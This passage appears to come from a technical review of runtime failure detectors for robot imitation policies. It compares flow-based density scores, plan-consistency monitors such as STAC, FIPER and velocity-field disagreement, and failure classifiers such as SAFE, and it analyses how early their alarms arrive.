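$$f(O, 0) \approx \mathbb{E}[Z] - O = -O, \qquad \hat Z = O + f(O, 0) \approx 0.$$

For example, suppose the observation is the single number 3 and is paired with noise values of −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The directions from the observation to the noise values are −4.2, −2.7 and −2.1. Their average is −3, so one step from 3 lands at 0.

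A perfectly trained network would therefore send every familiar observation to the center, whether it was common or rare. A high score means that the network failed to output −O, which is most likely when the input is unlike its training data. logpZO then resembles random network distillation or an autoencoder, which also measure how badly a network reproduces a known target. The typicality objection no longer applies, because a familiar observation should get a low score. But the score is no longer a likelihood, although Xu and colleagues present it as one. Its good results would then be weak evidence about whether low likelihood identifies unfamiliar states.

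A later comparison fits this interpretation. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested several detectors on four tasks from their earlier BotFails dataset and two new ones. The AUC of logpZO averaged 0.669 on the BotFails tasks and 0.671 on the new ones, close to an autoencoder's 0.656 and 0.663. The full log density, logpO, averaged only 0.530 and 0.467, about chance level. The similarity between logpZO and the autoencoder doesn't prove the interpretation, since two scores can perform similarly for different reasons.

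### Data in separate clusters

Flows also have trouble with data that form separate clusters. A bell curve is a single connected piece, and a flow can stretch or squeeze it but cannot split it. Suppose a gripper is always either closed at 0 cm or open at 8 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm around each value. If both positions are equally common, a reading of 4 cm maps to the center of the noise and gets the lowest squared length, like the upright tissue flap in the earlier example.

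The full density can correct this only if the flow maps the whole gap to a very small interval of the noise. Suppose the network shrinks lengths in the gap only by a factor of 100. The density at 4 cm is then 0.399 × 0.01, or about 0.004 per centimeter, compared with about 2 at the center of each cluster, so the log density is lower by about 6.

That difference would be obvious with a single reading, but in the example with 100 numbers, the log density of ordinary states already varies by about 7, so a half-open gripper would hardly stand out. Feng and colleagues show these bridges of false density, which they call filaments, in simple two-dimensional examples. They also say that trying to fit separated clusters exactly can make training unstable and the computed likelihoods unreliable.

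A larger network can squeeze the gap harder, but it takes more memory and computation. Feng and colleagues instead change the shape of the noise. They draw a point from the ordinary bell curve, and a small network decides with what probability to keep it. If the network rejects the point, they draw again, up to T times, and they keep the last point regardless. Rejecting most points in some region leaves a gap there, so the noise can have as many clusters as the data. For an object of class y, its density is

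$$p(z \mid y) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a(z \mid y)\,\pi(z)}{c_y} + \alpha\,\pi(z), \qquad \alpha = (1-c_y)^{T-1}.$$

π is the bell curve, a is the probability of keeping a point, and c_y is the average of a. A share α of the points comes from the last draw, which is always kept, so these points still follow π. If the network keeps half of all points and T is 11, α is about 0.001.

Feng and colleagues tested this on images that contained objects an object detector had never learned. The table compares four ways of modeling the detector's class scores.

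| Model of the class scores | Pascal VOC (AUC) | MS COCO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow with bell-curve noise | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Flow with reshaped noise, no class labels | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Flow with reshaped noise and class labels | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| Mixture of bell curves, no flow | 0.931 | 0.924 |

The ordinary flow did no better than the mixture, a much simpler model. Reshaping the noise alone helped only slightly. The best version also used class labels and a training objective that balances fitting the density against telling the classes apart. With class labels but without that objective, the AUC on Pascal VOC was 0.919.

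The team also tested the flow on a flying inspection robot. They trained the robot's object detector on 1,000 synthetic images of a valve and a small crawler robot, and the flow had to flag real objects as unfamiliar. It was less accurate than on the public datasets, perhaps because the synthetic images looked realistic, but it still beat the alternatives and added little computing time. These tests concern unfamiliar objects in single images, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the order in which observations arrive.

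### Ordinary readings in the wrong order

Order matters because a sequence can go wrong even when each reading in it is common. Suppose a robot stirs a pot once a second in the demonstrations but twice a second today. The spoon passes through the same positions in the same proportions, so a density over single positions is unchanged.

This is why Baumgartner and colleagues object to relying on the likelihood of observations. In their conditional flow, the designer sets a rule in advance for how the latent state should change over time, and training fits the flow so that normal observations map to sequences that follow this rule. The monitor then uses a goodness-of-fit test to compare the whole distribution of deviations from the rule with the expected distribution.

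Consider a designer who chooses the rule

$$z_t = 0.8\,z_{t-1} + 0.6\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where ε_t is standard Gaussian noise. If a sensor freezes at a reading that maps to z = 0, every ε_t is 0. That is the most probable value at each step, so a density score would rate the frozen sensor as the most ordinary behavior possible. But over 50 steps the squares of ε_t should add up to about 50 ± 10, and here they add up to 0. A goodness-of-fit test would reject the sequence at once. Such a test builds in the idea of typicality and applies it to how the state changes.

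Baumgartner and colleagues report that their method reliably detects changes in frequency, amplitude and sensor noise in both synthetic and real time series. For a robot monitor, the method has two likely drawbacks. The test needs a window of readings before it can detect anything, which delays the alarm, and the flow has to fit many phases of a task to one prescribed rule.

### A flow inside a safety filter

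Seo and colleagues compared flows with ensemble disagreement, the measure that their safety filter UNISafe uses to detect unreliable predictions. They used the simulated car, and the only training data were 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden area. They set each detector's threshold using the same held-out data and trained a separate safety filter with each detector. They then checked whether each filter correctly identified unsafe states, meaning those from which the car can no longer avoid failing. The car is simple enough that they could compute the exact answer for comparison.

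| Detector in the filter | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow over the latent state | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |
| Flow over the latent state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Variation in the ensemble's mean predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |

The flow over the latent state alone missed 44 percent of the unsafe states. It cannot detect false predictions that look familiar, such as the car's jump out of a hazard. Giving the flow the action as well mostly fixes this problem.

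The remaining difference between 0.92 and 0.94 is small and partly due to where the calibration happened to set each threshold. The flow correctly classified more of the safe states, and the ensemble more of the unsafe ones.

In the block-pulling task, the filter failed in 24 percent of runs with a flow and 20 percent with ensemble disagreement, a difference of only about twice its standard error. The flow version also overrode fewer of the policy's actions, 28 percent compared with 38, so a stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap. Seo and colleagues attribute the flow's weaker result to likelihood being hard to model in many dimensions. The latent state had 1,536 dimensions in this task and 544 in the car task.

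In Yu and colleagues' tests of action filters, by contrast, a flow score that also took the action into account clearly beat ensemble disagreement. Both studies show that a flow can be a useful detector if it receives the action, but their results differ on whether an ensemble is better.

### How flow scores did in other groups' tests

Several groups have used FAIL-Detect's flow as a baseline for their own detectors. The table shows their results. Where a group named the flow score it used, that score was logpZO. The measures differ between rows, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

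| Study | Measure | FAIL-Detect's flow | The group's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Balanced accuracy, five tasks | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Ward and colleagues | Accuracy, 16 runs | 0.893 | 0.920 |
| Rolland and colleagues' earlier study | AUC, BotFails | 0.652 | 0.705 |
| Rolland and colleagues, *Robot-WATCHDOG* | AUC, four BotFails tasks | 0.669 | 0.891 |
| Rolland and colleagues, *Robot-WATCHDOG* | AUC, two new tasks | 0.671 | 0.876 |
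| RC-NF | AUC, simulated anomalies | 0.718 | 0.931 |
| ContactGuard | AUC, range over four objects | 0.284 to 0.840 | 0.904 to 0.966 |

The flow did worse in every comparison, but proponents of the competing methods chose the settings each time. The margins also vary widely, and in Ward and colleagues' test the difference is less than half a run.

The groups may not have computed the same score. Römer and colleagues describe logpZO as the squared length of the noise at the end of the full path, not after a single step. Ward and colleagues describe it as the negative log probability under a "zero-order" flow, but Xu and colleagues use Z for the noise and O for the observation. If Ward and colleagues included the volume correction, their result is about logpO.

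The alarm results also depend on the threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* compares actual alarms by averaging over nominal false-alarm rates from 80 to 95 percent, far above the 5 percent usually used with FAIL-Detect. At those settings, logpZO flagged 73 percent of the normal time steps in the BotFails tasks, which is weak evidence of how it would perform at a sensible threshold. The AUC values in the table don't have this problem because they don't require a threshold.

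A flow's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. On storing dishes, logpZO reached an AUC of 0.846 and beat the best *Robot-WATCHDOG* detector (0.777). On sorting groceries, it scored 0.513, about chance. Rolland and colleagues argue that errors such as handling the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place often change the image only slightly, so an image-based detector can easily miss them.

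Their own detectors instead track the positions of the objects and the gripper. The one in the table compares these paths with the demonstrations and checks whether the objects move together as they should. Another predicts where the objects will go next and uses the prediction error as its score. Rolland and colleagues also fitted a flow to the features this second detector computes from the objects' movements, which separates the effect of the flow from that of its input. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare failures. A random score would get about 0.22 on either task.

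| Score | Setting a table | Sorting waste on a conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Full log density of whole observations (logpO) | 0.188 | 0.225 |
| logpZO | 0.266 | 0.392 |
| Full log density of object-movement features | 0.782 | 0.486 |
| Prediction error for the objects | 0.800 | 0.497 |

A full log density was no better than chance on whole observations but nearly matched prediction on object-movement features. The flow was less consistent, and its results on table setting varied more between training runs. Still, most of the difference between the worst and best scores in this table comes from the model's input, not from the choice between density and prediction.

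## Does an unfamiliar state mean a coming failure?

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states would make mistakes as a failure detector, because a policy can succeed in a new scene and fail in an ordinary one. A towel-folding robot like the one in FAIL-Detect's tests can end up in any of four situations:

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | It folds a flat red towel twice. | The towel is flat and red, but the gripper closes just short of the edge and lifts nothing. |
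| Unfamiliar scene | A blue spatula lies beside the towel, and the robot folds the towel anyway. | The towel starts out crumpled, and the robot can't find an edge to fold. |

An alarm for unfamiliar scenes is correct for the ordinary fold and the crumpled towel. It goes off falsely for the spatula and misses the gripper that closes short of the edge, at least until the arm rises without the towel.

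### When most unfamiliar scenes are harmless

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, 100 of them in unfamiliar scenes. The policy generalizes well, so only 10 of those 100 runs fail. Of the 900 runs in familiar scenes, 20 fail. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes raises 100 alarms, and 90 of them are false. It also misses 20 of the 30 failures. A better density model wouldn't help, because the detector already classifies every scene correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

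Test results from Römer and colleagues allow the same calculation for real policies. In three simulated tasks, they ran a policy in ordinary scenes and in altered scenes, with changes such as blocks of a different size. The last three columns below, calculated from their success rates, show how a detector would do if it flagged every altered scene and no ordinary one.

| Task | Success, ordinary scenes | Success, altered scenes | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
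|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% of 100 runs | 57% of 300 runs | 92% | 66% | 0.63 |
| Stacking blocks | 60% of 200 runs | 36% of 600 runs | 83% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40% of 150 runs | 29% of 150 runs | 54% | 42% | 0.56 |

A detector can exceed these figures by also catching runs that start in an ordinary scene and drift into unfamiliar states later. The flow score logpZO reached 0.67 on sorting and 0.69 on stacking, so it must respond to more than the altered objects. Unfamiliarity that develops during a run seems to be a better sign of a coming failure than an unusual starting scene.

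In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a large vision-language-action (VLA) policy that follows written instructions, and changed only the images it received. On five simulated household tasks, it failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images, in 83 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view, and in none when the colors were rescaled. An alarm for unfamiliar images would have been wrong in every recolored run, and it would have had no unfamiliar image to detect at the start of the 43 unaltered runs that failed. The absence of failures in the recolored runs is odd, since recoloring should hardly improve a policy, so that condition is weak evidence.

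### Alarm levels in a changed scene

The false alarms get worse when the threshold is set from ordinary runs only, which is why some of the detectors that Xu and colleagues tested flagged nearly every run in altered real scenes. Such thresholds worked well in their simulated tests with a bumped camera. Xu and colleagues conclude that their real policies were more sensitive to the changes than their simulated ones.

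The conformal guarantee fails here because the new successful runs come from a different distribution than the calibration runs, so the two sets are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the highest score in an ordinary successful run follows a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 11.6 then gives false alarms in 5 percent of such runs. If a spatula on the table adds 3 to every score, the mean rises to 13, and 91 percent of successful runs set off the alarm. Römer and colleagues give the same explanation for why their false-alarm rates exceeded the target. Mahato and Ren describe their threshold as a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee.

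Xu and colleagues then improved the results by setting new thresholds from successful runs in the altered scenes, 17 for the towel task and 20 for the spill task. The policy folded the towel in only 58 percent of the altered runs, so 17 successes require about 29 attempts, and the robot makes them before it has a usable monitor. Another change of scene could require another round of runs. Recalibration can also make the monitor miss failures. In the bell curve example, the new threshold would be 14.6, so a failure that peaks at 14 would go unnoticed.

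Xu and colleagues defend the detectors by saying that the successful runs in altered scenes were often slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. This is a reasonable point from an operator's perspective, since a jerky arm near a person is a concern even if the towel ends up folded. But the team had defined success by the final result, and relabeling runs because the detector scored them badly would make the detector right by definition. A fair test would have people grade the quality of each run without knowing its score.

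### Checking whether successive plans agree

Researchers who monitor the policy argue that an unfamiliar object, such as a spatula, matters only if it changes what the robot does. Using unfamiliar scenes to predict failure presumes that the policy can't handle them, whereas the policy's planned actions can show whether it can. The argument is stronger for VLAs because they are expected to handle new tasks and scenes. *SAFE* (2025) calls it overly restrictive to treat every unseen scenario as a failure for such policies.

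Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a monitor called Sentinel on this idea in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also presents Sentinel. The monitor has a fast component and a slow one.

The fast component is STAC, which Xu and colleagues compared with their flow. A policy that outputs action chunks makes a new plan before finishing the old one. In the T-pushing task, each plan covers 16 actions, and the robot carries out 8 before it plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one therefore cover the same period, and STAC measures how well they agree.

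Comparing a single old plan with a single new one would not work. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, two random plans disagree half the time even though nothing is wrong. STAC instead draws a batch of plans at each planning step and measures the distance D between the two distributions. It adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

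Here k is the number of actions the robot carries out between plans, π̄ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in the old plans, and π̃ is their distribution in the new ones. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one.

STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's slow component covers these cases by giving a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asking whether the policy is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. The team considers this acceptable because a robot that stalls or wanders rarely needs an immediate response. An alarm from either component stops the robot.

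In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs. The table shows how the detectors did in those runs.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to familiar scenes (three versions) | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with video | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel | 100% | 10% |

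All three versions of the scene detector flagged every run, so their alarms could not distinguish failures from successes. This is the clearest evidence for watching the policy, although the test put scene detectors at a disadvantage. Agia and colleagues summed every detector's score over the whole run, so a score that is slightly high at every step will eventually cross a threshold set from ordinary runs. Scene similarity did well in the T-pushing task, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure, but STAC was still the only detector there with a balanced accuracy above 90 percent.

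Running totals can also make STAC look better than it is. A failed run often lasts longer than a successful one, so its total can grow larger even if no single step looks unusual. Römer and colleagues found that such totals did much better on tasks where failed runs were far longer than successful ones.

When most of the failures were of the consistent kind, STAC caught only 44 percent of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. The vision-language models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the speed and accuracy of current ones.

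### Measuring how scattered the plans are

STAC's score can rise when a policy makes a choice, even if the run is going well. For example, half the plans might go left around an obstacle and half right while both routes are open, then all go left one step later. The score rises because the two distributions of plans differ. FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how scattered the plans are at a single moment.

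FIPER samples a batch of plans and divides the space they pass through into small cells. For each future time step, it counts the share p_c of plans that put the gripper in cell c and computes the entropy,

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

which it then adds up over the steps of the plan. Suppose there are 32 plans. If all of them put the gripper in the same cell, the entropy is 0. If 16 go left and 16 go right, it is 1. If they spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3. The variance of the positions would be a worse measure, because two tight groups far apart can have a larger variance than plans scattered at random.

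FIPER's other signal is random network distillation, which measures unfamiliarity and came second to logpZO in FAIL-Detect's simulated tests. FIPER applies it to features from the policy's own encoder, so details that the encoder filters out can't set off the alarm. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are above their thresholds.

Over five tasks, the entropy score alone had an average balanced accuracy of 0.74, unfamiliarity alone 0.67, and the two together 0.78. Most of the gain over entropy alone came from one task, a real robot pushing a chair, where adding the unfamiliarity test raised balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96. Accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85 when a real robot folded a rope into a pretzel, and changed by at most 0.01 on each of the three simulated tasks. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each.

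The results don't show that plans are always the better signal. On the chair task, logpZO, which uses only observations, did much better than the entropy score. Römer and colleagues also report that, on average, observation scores differed more between successful and failed runs than action scores did.

### Comparing two copies of the policy

Plans can be scattered simply because the demonstrators did the task in different ways. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) try to measure only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. Their score applies to large policies that use flow matching to turn random noise into an action chunk.

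The team fine-tunes the same pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. The two copies learn similar velocity fields where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) measures this difference. If both copies are equally likely to choose left or right, their fields match and the score is close to zero, even if the plans vary widely.

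The score comes from a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For exact velocity fields u¹ and u² that produce the action distributions p¹ and p²,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s) \big\rVert^2\, ds,$$

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action) and x_s is a point on the way, generated by the first field. The formula needs only the velocities, so it avoids the divergence term that makes a flow's full density slow to compute. The policies take ten steps, at s = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at the last step, which accounts for nearly half of the total weight. Disagreement about almost finished actions therefore matters most.

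VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, averaged over the T-pushing task, simulated household tasks with altered scenes, and three real tasks with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The next best detector, logpZO, was 8 points lower. VFD was more accurate overall because it gave fewer false alarms, flagging 19 percent of successful runs compared with 42 percent for logpZO. However, these figures imply that VFD caught fewer failures, about 63 percent compared with about 70 percent for logpZO.

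VFD still measures unfamiliarity, but it measures what is unfamiliar to the policy. Its score appears to track task difficulty. On ten long household tasks, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues compared the VFD score for the first images of each task with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation between the score and the failure rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 across three policies. For FIPER's entropy score, it ranged from −0.29 to 0.31.

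Running a second copy of the policy slows planning. On the real tasks, two copies had a balanced accuracy of 73 percent and added 89 milliseconds to each plan, while four copies reached 78 percent and added 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to the policy's weights, instead of training a second copy, reached 68 percent and added 29 milliseconds. STAC and the entropy score were another 14 to 25 points lower, around or below chance. Because the copies share a pretrained model and the same data, they can make the same mistake, and measuring their disagreement won't reveal it.

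### Learning from failures

A monitor could instead learn directly what failure looks like. SAFE does this for VLAs, using features from the policy's last layer. In plots of these features for a VLA on ten household tasks, failing runs ended up in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score. Each run needs only a label of success or failure, not the time at which it went wrong. In the simpler version, the network gives each time step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond per step.

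SAFE was tested both on tasks in its training data and on tasks left out of it. The table gives the average AUC over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark.

| Detector | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 |

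SAFE's advantage is small on familiar tasks and larger on new ones. The table shows that a small trained classifier carries over to new tasks better than distances or densities computed on the same features. It doesn't compare learning from failures with learning from successes alone, because every detector in it used both successful and failed runs. With logpZO, for example, the team fitted one flow to successful runs and another to failed runs, and took the difference between their scores.

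Failed runs also take a lot of work to collect. For its tests on a real robot, *SAFE* recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in all. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) also aims for a monitor for imitation policies that isn't tied to one task, and it cites the control theory behind the safety filters described earlier, namely barrier functions and reachability.

Training a detector on failures doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognize the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs with the black rectangle, it separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. A score based on how much the planned actions varied when the image shifted slightly had an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance, so monitoring planned actions doesn't always work either.

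The AUC of 0.972 is probably too high, since the training and test runs began from the same positions. The same classifier's AUC fell to 0.689 on runs with a shifted camera image. The classifier also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run with unaltered images. Frequent warnings are expected because the threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores at individual steps, not of each run's highest score.

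Two results from earlier sections modestly support using labeled failures. Adding a failure classifier improved Liu and colleagues' monitor, and UNISafe had fewer failures than a filter that learned only from successes, though it completed barely more runs.

### Requiring both alarms or either one

A designer with two signals has to decide whether the robot should stop when either one is high or only when both are. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 10 failures happened in unfamiliar scenes and 20 in familiar ones. Suppose a second detector, which measures how scattered the plans are, goes off in 80 percent of failures and 10 percent of successes, whether or not the scene is familiar.

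| Alarm rule | Alarms | False alarms | Failures caught (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Scattered plans | 121 | 97 | 24 |
| Both | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Either | 204 | 178 | 26 |

Requiring both greatly increases the share of correct alarms, to nearly half. But the rule misses 22 of 30 failures, because it cannot flag a failure in a scene that looks familiar throughout.

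Römer and colleagues measured this trade-off for FIPER's two signals. They used several kinds of threshold, including a conformal band like FAIL-Detect's and a more sensitive one that treats each time step separately.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Both | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% |
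| Either | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% |

With the conformal band, requiring both signals cut false alarms from 82 to 16 percent of successful runs but raised missed failures from 2 to 28 percent. FIPER's main results use the threshold for individual steps, which catches more failures but has no guarantee on the false-alarm rate of whole runs. Even with the conformal band, false alarms exceeded the set limit, which the team varied between 1 and 10 percent, because most tests used altered scenes.

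FIPER missed far fewer failures than the rule requiring both alarms did in the 1,000-run example. Most of FIPER's test runs involved altered objects, so most failures came with something unfamiliar to detect. The same rule would probably be less useful for a robot that works mainly in ordinary scenes and occasionally fails there.

The choice also affects the false-alarm guarantee under ordinary conditions. If each alarm goes off in at most 5 percent of successful runs, requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5 percent, while accepting either can raise it to as much as 10 percent. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either alarm where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment. They recommend a constant conformal threshold for that version. With that threshold, the monitor caught 93 percent of failures but still flagged 57 percent of successful runs.

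## How long before a failure does the alarm come?

Many studies report that their monitors detect failures early, but they define "early" relative to different events. Some definitions include alarms that come after an object has already fallen to the floor.

### Three meanings of "early"

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug across a table when its grip starts to loosen.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
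| 12.0 s | The grip starts to loosen |
| 12.7 s | Last moment at which a command to tighten the grip can save the mug (the point of no return) |
| 13.0 s | The mug visibly slips |
| 13.4 s | The mug lands on the table |
| 30.0 s | The run times out |

An alarm at 12.9 seconds comes 17.1 seconds before the run ends and 0.1 seconds before the mug visibly slips, but 0.2 seconds too late to save the mug. The next table gives the same three measures for other alarms.

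| Alarm | Relative to the end of the run | Relative to the visible slip | Relative to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4 s | 17.6 s early | 0.6 s early | 0.3 s early |
| 12.9 s | 17.1 s early | 0.1 s early | 0.2 s late |
| 13.2 s | 16.8 s early | 0.2 s late | 0.5 s late |
| 18.0 s | 12.0 s early | 5.0 s late | 5.3 s late |

All four alarms come before the end of the run, but only the first leaves time to save the mug. The alarm at 13.2 seconds comes after the mug starts to slip but before it lands, so whether it is early depends on which of those events counts as the start of the failure.

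If a person needs two seconds to take over, the alarm has to come by 10.7 seconds, before the grip starts to loosen. A monitor that checks only the present state has nothing to detect at that point.

However, a robot can recover from some failures. The drop was unavoidable after 12.7 seconds, but if the mug lands unbroken, the robot can pick it up and still complete the task. In that case, reacting quickly to the drop may be enough.

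### What each study timed

| Study | What it timed | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Alarm time from the start of the run, compared with the mean length of successful runs | logpZO among the three fastest scores in 7 of 8 simulated settings | Early relative to the end of the run |
| Römer and colleagues | Alarm time as a share of the time limit | FIPER 0.30, logpZO 0.35 | Early relative to the end of the run |
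| Römer, Seeliger and colleagues | Accuracy, with less credit for later alarms | VFD 0.60 | Timing and accuracy mixed in one number |
| Liu and colleagues | Steps between alarms and human takeovers | 30.1 on threading, against 60.7 for ThriftyDAgger | Closeness to a takeover, before or after it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Computing time for one camera frame | 87 milliseconds | Fast reaction |
| Huang and colleagues | Delay between the start of a failure and the alarm | 0.98 seconds on average | Reaction, usually fast |
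| Zheng and colleagues | Time between the monitor's check and the closing of the gripper | 0.5 seconds | Anticipation of a failed grasp |

ContactGuard, by Zheng and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that a monitor can anticipate failures. Liu and colleagues designed their monitor to anticipate failures, but their timing measure can't show whether it does.

### Alarms timed against the length of a run

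In their FAIL-Detect tests, Xu and colleagues recorded the step at which each score first crossed its threshold. They called an average alarm time practical if it was shorter than the average successful run. The flow score logpZO was the fastest in three of the eight simulated settings. On the real robots, its alarms also came well before successful runs usually ended.

This comparison doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. A policy that drops a piece early may keep moving until the time limit, so an alarm long after the drop can still come before a successful run would have finished. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, the score jumped as the object slipped or the fold failed, not before.

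The comparison is more useful for identifying slow detectors. In all eight settings, STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree, raised its alarms later than the average successful run ended. On the ordinary version of Square, successful runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and STAC's average alarm came at step 352. If the lengths of successful runs follow a bell curve, a timer that goes off at step 184 would flag only 5 percent of them. It would also flag every failed run still going at that step, on average 168 steps sooner than STAC.

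Much of STAC's delay came from its threshold. With the time-varying band from FAIL-Detect instead, its average alarm on Square came at step 119 rather than step 352. In six of the eight settings, its alarms then came sooner than the average length of a successful run.

A detector can also have an early average alarm time while missing most failures. On Can with the shifted camera, the new band moved STAC's average alarm from step 386 to step 208, but its weighted accuracy was only 0.05. That measure weights the true positive rate by the share of successful runs, which was 84 percent, so STAC caught at most about 6 percent of the failures. The formula for the average alarm time also doesn't restrict it to failed runs, so early false alarms could lower the average.

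Römer and colleagues avoid the second problem by averaging only over failed runs that the monitor caught. They divide the alarm time by the task's time limit, so a longer limit makes the same alarm look earlier. On the chair-pushing task, the limit was 22 steps but the average run took 8. FIPER's average of 0.27 there means an alarm after about 6 steps, roughly three quarters of the way through an average run. On the other four tasks, its alarms came between 39 and 51 percent of the way through.

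Their timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) combines timing with accuracy. A caught failure normally adds 1 to the count of true positives. Here it adds 1 − d, where d is the alarm time as a share of the limit:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{caught}} (1 - d_i) + \text{true negative rate}\right].$$

A monitor scores 0.5 if it flags every run at the first step, if it never raises an alarm, or if it identifies every failure correctly but only at the last step. FIPER averaged 0.65 and logpZO averaged 0.60.

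Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the score that compares two copies of a policy, had a TWA of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 0.72 in tests by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues. The average alarm time follows approximately from these figures, because

$$\text{average } d \approx \frac{2\,(\text{balanced accuracy} - \text{TWA})}{\text{true positive rate}}.$$

For FIPER, the formula gives 2 × (0.78 − 0.65)/0.91, or 0.29, close to the reported 0.30. For VFD, which detected about 63 percent of failures, it gives 0.38, so VFD's correct alarms came, on average, a little more than a third of the way to the time limit. Neither study marked when the failures began, so these times don't show whether the alarms came before or after that point.

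### Alarms timed from the start of the failure

To measure a monitor's delay, someone has to decide when each failure began. Huang and colleagues already knew the start times of the failures they had deliberately caused in simulation. For the others, they had three people mark the start in the recordings and averaged their answers. They replayed the recordings at their original speed and measured how long the surgical monitor took to raise an alarm, including its computing time.

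The average delay was 0.98 seconds for the 306 failures that the wrist-camera detector caught. It was 0.07 seconds both when blood droplets covered the camera and when tissue slipped from the gripper, but 1.8 seconds for an insecure grasp on a needle and 3.4 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. The standard deviation over all failures was 1.7 seconds, so some alarms came much later than average.

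On 192 failures that both methods caught with the wrist camera, the monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.54 seconds sooner than logpZO. Delays on the simulated tasks look longer than they would on a real robot, because the simulation ran at about a fifth of normal speed. The 0.44-second delay for a slipping needle covers only about three of the policy's steps.

These tests could not show whether the alarm anticipates failures, because Huang and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the score was above the threshold at or after the failure's marked start. An earlier alarm did not count if the score fell back below the threshold before that point.

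The benchmark for RC-NF has a similar limitation. Zhou and colleagues labeled every step before the fault normal and every later step abnormal, so an early rise in the score would have lowered RC-NF's accuracy. The faults also gave little or no warning. A worn gripper pad or a poor grip may cause small movements before the object falls, but the benchmark's sudden loss of friction does not.

RC-NF's published response time of under 100 milliseconds is the time it takes to process one frame. It doesn't include the wait for any further frames the score needs to cross the threshold, which may matter because each score covers a window of 12 time steps. On a consumer graphics card, tracking the objects took 50 milliseconds, sampling points from their outlines took 1.7, running the flow took 30 (about a third of the total), and everything else took 5.

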